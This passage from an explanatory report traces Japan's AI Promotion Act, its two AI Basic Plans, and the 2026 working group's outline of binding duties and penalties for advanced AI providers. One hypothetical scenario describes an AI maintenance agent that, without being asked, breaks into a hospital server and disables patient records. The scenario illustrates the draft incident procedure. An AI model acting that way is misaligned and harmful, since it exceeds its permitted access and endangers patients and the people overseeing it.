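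Many accounts say the government can also sanction the company by publishing its name. In January 2025, before the bill was submitted, the news agency Jiji reported that the government planned to allow the naming of offenders but leave out penalties and improvement orders, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *日本:国会提出予定のAI法案、人権侵害などに関わったAI事業者名を公表できるようにする方針* (2025). After the bill passed, The Japan News wrote that the law authorised disclosure of names. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a lawyer's overview, also describes naming as a government power.

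The Act does not mention publicly naming companies. Article 16 refers only to guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures", and the recipients can include "other people" besides businesses and researchers. Fukuoka thinks the government could rely on this article to name a malicious company and protect the public. This reading is plausible, but a company could dispute it. FPF expects bad publicity to be a powerful deterrent in Japan, where companies value their reputations highly. It would matter much less to a fraudster or to a foreign company with few Japanese customers.

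### Beside the EU AI Act

The EU regulates AI products according to their risk, while Japan's Act mainly organises the government's own work. The table draws on FPF's comparison and the interim report's summary of EU law.

| | AI Promotion Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Economic growth and better lives through AI | Protection of health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Risk categories | None | Four levels, with a ban on the most dangerous uses |
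| Duties of businesses | Cooperate with government measures | Assess high-risk systems before sale; meet transparency rules for some others |
| General-purpose models | No separate rules | Technical documents and disclosure of training data; also evaluations and incident reports for models with systemic risk, such as those trained with more than 10^25 calculations |
| Highest fine | None | 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |

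South Korea took an approach in between. Its December 2024 law also promotes AI, but it places duties on "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and energy, with fines of up to 30 million won, or about 21,000 dollars.

### The debate over the light touch

Supporters of the Act rejected the criticism that a law without penalties must be ineffective. Fukuoka argued that rules for medical AI belong in the law on medicines and medical devices, and rules for automated cars in the law on road vehicles, because lawmakers can balance the interests in each field more precisely there. A single set of penalties for all AI would suit many uses badly and might discourage innovation. Habuka considered the approach reasonable because AI mostly increases existing risks and seldom creates new kinds. Another advantage was that guidelines can be revised quickly.

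The government also hoped that light rules would attract developers and investment, but there was little evidence that they would. Japan invested little, according to the Cabinet Office's summary, but regulation could hardly have been the main cause because Japan had no AI law at the time. FPF noted that data, computing power and skilled people also affect where companies invest.

The case against the Act is that it leaves gaps where sector laws do not apply. A ministry can keep a medical device off the market, but a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses and belong to no sector. If such a model could help someone build a weapon, no ministry could use the Act to require a test before release. Taira and Shiozaki had tried to close this gap with the LDP's 2024 outline. Habuka notes that the study group rejected regulating only large foundation models, and the group offered no other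 way to identify the most dangerous ones. Fukuoka also acknowledged that some sector laws had not caught up with AI.

Early in 2025, members of parliament raised concerns about DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose answers described the disputed Senkaku Islands as Chinese territory. By Habuka's account, Ishiba replied that the planned law would allow officials to give guidance first and take stronger measures if that failed. The Act provides only for guidance, apart from undefined "other necessary measures".

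Habuka also warned that if the government published or criticised what companies voluntarily disclosed, those that cooperated would suffer while those that refused escaped attention. Habuka wanted officials to collect good practice and handle sensitive information carefully, and called for open discussions in place of the study group's closed ones. Small companies would also need practical help, because many start-ups cannot afford safety specialists.

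### The Headquarters and the first AI Basic Plan

The AI Strategy Headquarters first met on 12 September 2025 and discussed an outline of the plan. Ishiba told ministers that AI was crucial to security and that they had to put support in place promptly, The Japan Times reported. Two bodies support the Headquarters: a council of about forty officials under the minister for AI strategy, and a panel of experts whom the prime minister appoints. Both parliamentary committees had asked for an expert body.

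The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, describes its contents. Like the Act, the plan starts from the premise that Japan lags behind in AI. It presents AI as a response to population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages, and aims to turn Japan's reputation for reliability into an advantage in "trustworthy AI". The plan has four policies: faster use of AI, stronger development, leadership in governance, and a lasting transformation of society.

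Some of the measures are concrete. The government is to build an AI platform for its own staff, partly to show others how to buy and use AI safely. It plans to connect data from medicine, education and construction, fields where Japan has good records, and to review laws that may need changing, including the personal data law. It will set benchmarks for progress and revise the plan at least once a year.

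The draft budget for fiscal 2026 gives a clearer idea of the priorities.

| Policy | Draft budget, billion yen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 455.9 | 90.7% |
| Use | 43.8 | 8.7% |
| Transformation of society | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| Governance | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 502.7 | 100% |

More than three quarters of the total, 387.3 billion yen, was for a foundation model that handles several kinds of data, for use in robots and other physical AI. The government was again betting on Japan's strength in manufacturing, as it had in 2017. Funding for the use of AI covered both better services at public job centres and research on unmanned combat vehicles, the kind of application Shiokawa had wanted to ban. Governance received very little, although the Act relies on officials to notice harm, understand it and give sound advice.

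Four days before the plan, the Headquarters issued the guideline that Article 13 requires. It recommends matching precautions to the level of risk, involving the people affected, managing risks throughout a system's life and responding quickly when they change. Businesses should also be transparent, keep their systems safe, prepare to maintain services during disruption, and consider others' interests when they use data. The guideline also covers foreign companies. Like the more detailed AI Guidelines for Business, it is not binding, as Chambers notes.

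On 26 December the government published a separate draft code on intellectual property, which it said followed the intent of the Act. Companies that offer generative AI would adopt its principles or explain publicly why they had not, and the draft had no fines either. The companies would describe the types of data they trained on and, if a person with a possible legal claim asked, check whether that data included particular web pages. This would help authors find out whether a company had trained on their work. The copyright exception of 2018 allows such training without permission in most cases.

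## The move towards binding duties, 2026

Sanae Takaichi, who succeeded Ishiba as prime minister in October 2025, wanted a fuller AI Basic Plan before the cabinet had approved the first one. On 19 December 2025 she told ministers to add investment targets, regulatory reform, training and a data strategy by the following summer, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper of April 2026. The AI Strategy Headquarters agreed the draft of the second plan on 10 July 2026. At the same meeting Takaichi announced a review of the AI Promotion Act. By late November the review had produced the outline of a bill with binding duties and penalties.

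### The second AI Basic Plan

The second plan's slogan is "Japan AX". AX, or AI transformation, means redesigning work, organisations and services on the assumption that AI is available. The plan concentrates on physical AI and on "vertical AI", meaning systems built for one field. In her remarks on 10 July, published by the prime minister's office, Takaichi named three groups of fields for joint public and private investment: fields that would make industry more competitive, such as robotics; fields short of workers; and strategic fields, such as defence and cybersecurity. Ministers were to build a domestic platform for developing physical AI and support the mass production of robots. The government would start the transformation in its own offices.

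Cabinet Office slides from the same month give the economic case. Over 30 years, the working-age population outside Tokyo fell by about 15 million, or a fifth. Business investment stayed at 80 to 90 trillion yen, and real wages rose by about 3 percent, compared with 50 percent in the United States. Officials cited an estimate that robots, automated driving and AI could cut working hours by 17.2 percent on average, equivalent to about 12 million workers. The savings would make up for most of the decline in workers only if they came in jobs that employers cannot fill.

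The government also set a target of 10 million AI-equipped robots in more than a dozen sectors by 2040. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reported a planned investment of about 6 billion dollars in a domestic AI model, which a consortium called Noetra is to develop.

In November the government tied this aim to national security. Japan will declare that it wants to be the leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). The government intends to include this goal in its three main security documents when it revises them at the end of the year, along with plans to rely less on foreign AI and to acquire technology that other countries cannot do without. In AI Strategy 2019, the government aimed to lead in particular industries, whereas the new goal is third place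 overall, which will be hard to check until the government says what it will measure.

The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, complained in its comments on the draft plan that the public had less than a week to respond. It asked for about a month and said it had made the same complaint about the guideline issued under the Act. In October a new council under the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, invited companies to report rules that obstruct the use of AI. 日本時事新聞 reported that the council's agenda included the legal monopolies of licensed professions, contracts made by AI agents, and the review of the Act.

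### Generative AI at work, by sector

At the 26 October meeting of the government's expert panel on AI strategy, officials showed how unevenly Japanese workplaces had taken up generative AI. The figures come from a July 2025 web survey of 96,156 workers by InfoCom Research, a Japanese research company, and appear in 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

| Sector | Workers reporting generative AI at their workplace |
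|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
| Finance | 38.5% |
| Energy | 32.3% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Health, care and welfare | 8.9% |

The percentages combine four answers: the employer had introduced generative AI throughout the organisation, had introduced it in some departments, left its use to those who wanted it, or was still testing it. A nurse whose hospital was running a single trial therefore counts the same as a bank clerk whose whole company used AI every day. The survey shows where workers knew of generative AI at their workplace, but not how much they used it or whether it saved time. It also leaves out other kinds of AI, such as image recognition in factories or vehicles.

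The differences between sectors are still large enough to be informative. Health and mobility, priorities since the 2017 roadmap, are at the bottom of the table with construction, which is also badly short of workers. The survey predates both basic plans, so it is better read as a baseline for the plans than as a measure of their results. Officials proposed a short-term plan for these sectors by the end of 2026. A separate working group, which includes Matsuo, is to choose better indicators by March 2027, including a measure of whether AI has changed how an organisation works.

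### What changed minds on regulation

The risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-assisted weapons development and loss of control of AI reopened the question of binding duties in 2026. A year earlier, the government's advisers had proposed no new rules for these risks. In its June draft of the second plan, the government stressed the growing danger of cyberattacks that exploit AI. It had in mind advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relayed a report by Jiji. In the draft, the government also called for more cooperation with foreign agencies and with the models' developers.

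The ruling LDP was already changing its language in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a white paper of 19 May with a chapter heading that proposes moving from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". In July Takaichi justified the review by saying that the government had to be able to evaluate high-performance AI, and she promised a stronger AISI for the same purpose.

Officials had also used Article 16 of the Act, which lets them make inquiries but not compel answers. In an outline of 18 November, the Cabinet Office's working group on the law said that some companies had not cooperated with the government's inquiries, 日本時事新聞 reported. The group did not identify the companies or the inquiries. Its best evidence for stronger powers is therefore hard to assess, because refusing to hand over safety tests after an attack would be much more serious than replying late to a broad questionnaire.

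In 2025, the advisers had feared that new rules would deter companies from working in Japan. By late 2026, the largest developers already had duties under EU and Californian law, so a Japanese rule with similar requirements would add less to their costs.

### The working group's design

The working group first met on 28 October. George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs the group, whose seven members are three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the meeting. He had helped write the LDP's 2024 proposal for binding duties, and he said that simply choosing between tighter and looser regulation was no longer adequate.

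The published minutes do not name speakers, but 日本時事新聞 summarised their arguments. One member said that voluntary information-gathering worked only in some areas, and that some disclosure might now need binding law. Another pointed out that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been infringed, which leaves it unclear whether officials can ask for a report when harm is only likely. Sector laws mostly apply close to the point of use, so they do not cover a model during development and testing. Other members wanted to keep the new law narrow, and warned that companies unsure whether it covered them would hold back.

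On 11 November the secretariat proposed dividing AI by capability and by risk:

| | Specified grave risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set level of capability | New statutory duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| All other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The specified risks are misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system that seriously disrupts society. They would not include the biased hiring service described earlier, which would stay under the existing rules.

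The duties would fall on companies that provide AI as a service. The secretariat reasoned that criminal and sector laws already deal with most wrongdoing by users, but few laws cover providers. A company that builds another firm's model into its own product would probably have lighter duties, because the working group thought the model's supplier was better placed to make it safe.

The outline of 18 November listed five matters for the law:

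- a duty to take measures against the specified risks;
- a duty to report serious harm, and a power for the state to demand information;
- powers to issue recommendations and orders;
- penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order;
- a larger role for AISI.

The working group called these penalties "indirect". A provider would commit an offence only if it later defied the state, not by developing a dangerous model or neglecting its safeguards. The group thought it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI.

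### A serious incident under the draft procedure

Suppose a Japanese software company sells a maintenance service that runs on a foreign developer's high-performance AI. While repairing a customer's network, the AI agent breaks into a hospital's server without being asked and disables the patient records. The draft procedure would apply mainly to the foreign developer.

1. The developer would have had a duty to guard against this beforehand. In a Kyodo report of late November, relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), one example of a required measure is to stop AI from unexpectedly entering other companies' servers. Another is to make it refuse questions about attack methods or biological weapons.
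2. After the break-in, the developer would have to report the harm. Officials could demand more information, for example the agent's logs and the results of earlier safety tests.
3. If officials found the safeguards inadequate, they would recommend improvements, such as stricter limits on the tools the agent can use.
4. If the developer ignored the recommendation, the government could order it to act.
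5. If the developer disobeyed the order, it would face a penalty.

The hospital could meanwhile sue for damages, and police could investigate if a person had directed the attack.

This sequence is practical because a criminal offence has to be precise, and nobody yet knows exactly which safeguards a powerful AI agent needs. Officials can examine one system and then write a precise order for it. This partly avoids the slowness of hard law, which worried the advisers in 2025.

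The disadvantage is that the first failure carries no penalty under the new law, however careless the developer was. The steps also take time, while a cyberattack can be over in hours. At the October meeting a member raised the possibility of emergency orders and of direct penalties where public safety was at stake, but the November list included neither.

The bill will have to settle whether a recommendation is binding in itself, because the drafting so far is inconsistent. When the working group explained indirect penalties, it referred to companies that ignore a recommendation or a request for a report. But its list of provisions attaches penalties to breaches of the reporting duty and of orders, and Kyodo also reports that an order would come between the recommendation and the penalty.

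### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI. 日本時事新聞 described the papers from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions. These three papers differ most on how much the law should require before anything goes wrong.

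Anthropic wanted the most regulation. It called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules, with government oversight, for companies developing the most advanced models. The rules would require incident reports and a risk report every six months. Anthropic also wanted a single evaluation and a single report to satisfy several countries, and suggested counting reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty. This would spare companies duplicate work, but those reports are unverified and sometimes little more than links, so the government would have to ask for more than the present format requires.

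Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed any duties that apply before a company releases a system. It proposed limiting incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan, and handling them through the existing cyber incident reporting system. Under this proposal, a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in time to prevent an attack would not have to report it. The working group has so far kept a duty to take safety measures, and wants the government to be able to collect information when serious harm is likely as well as after it has happened.

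SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese-language models, was more concerned about fairness. It argued that if the law did not apply to services run from abroad, the companies that took precautions in Japan would bear the whole burden. It also asked officials to demand only the information they need and to protect trade secrets.

The outline accommodated much of this. The working group promised to align the rules with foreign law, avoid duplicate procedures and take care with confidential information. Trade secrets remain a difficulty because the details of how a developer trained and tested a model are often both its most valuable secrets and what an investigator most needs to see. However, a law could let developers withhold these details from the public but not from the regulator.

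### Thresholds, open-weight models and foreign providers

The working group wants to cover AI that could play a central part in causing grave harm, but it has not set a numerical threshold. It compared EU and American state laws that set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training reaches 10^25 operations, while California and some other states apply their rules from 10^26, ten times as many. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and the state laws allow civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars.

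A developer can estimate computation before training begins and so knows at once whether the law applies. But as a member of the working group observed in October, developers will need less and less computation for the same result. A fixed threshold would then miss models as dangerous as those it was written for. That member wanted capability tests as well. These measure the danger more directly, but a developer learns the result only once the model exists, and a poor test can miss an ability that a skilled attacker later finds. A low computation threshold could determine which models are tested, and the test results could determine which of those carry the full duties.

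AISI is the obvious candidate to run those tests. The outline gives it a larger role but does not specify whether it could test a model without the company's consent, or what it would do after an incident. If the law leaves access voluntary, the government may rely on a developer's own results to decide whether the law covers that developer.

A second condition is use in Japan. The working group proposed to cover a foreign service if people use it to "a certain extent" in the country, and to exempt specialised systems that pose little risk. The usage condition makes the law easier to justify and enforce, since a company with many Japanese customers has something to lose. But it fits the risk less well, because an attacker abroad could use a model with no Japanese customers to shut down a Japanese port.

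Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to regulate. Google wanted the same safety standards to apply to them as to any other model. But a provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded the way it can quickly change a service on its own servers. Members also raised the case of an open-weight model whose developer nobody can identify, which would leave the government with no one to send an order to.

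Even a known foreign developer could ignore an order if it had no staff or assets in Japan. In October, members insisted that enforcement abroad had to be effective. The outline states that foreign services should "naturally" be covered, but it does not explain how officials would collect a fine or enforce an order overseas. In mid-November, Kyodo reported, according to IT Home, that the government had not yet worked out how to protect Japanese users if it regulated American developers.

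### The outline of 27 November

On 27 November the government presented the outline of a bill to amend the Act. The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, a duty that Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) took to be aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a longer version of the same report, confirms the duty to report serious incidents, the powers to issue recommendations and orders, and the penalties for companies that disobey orders.

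Two days later IT Home, citing Kyodo, reported that the penalties would apply to companies that have a certain number of users in Japan and whose high-performance AI could cause a serious incident. Users would not face penalties, and officials would set the detailed criteria later. The draft covers fewer subjects than the LDP's 2024 proposal. It concentrates on a few kinds of catastrophe and leaves out, for example, labels on AI-generated content.

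The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament, but has not announced a date. Kihara's council is due to publish an interim summary of the wider AI reforms by the end of December, and details of stronger AI governance are due in the new year. The next change for the many systems the bill would not cover is the March 2027 update of the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. A third AI Basic Plan is due around June.
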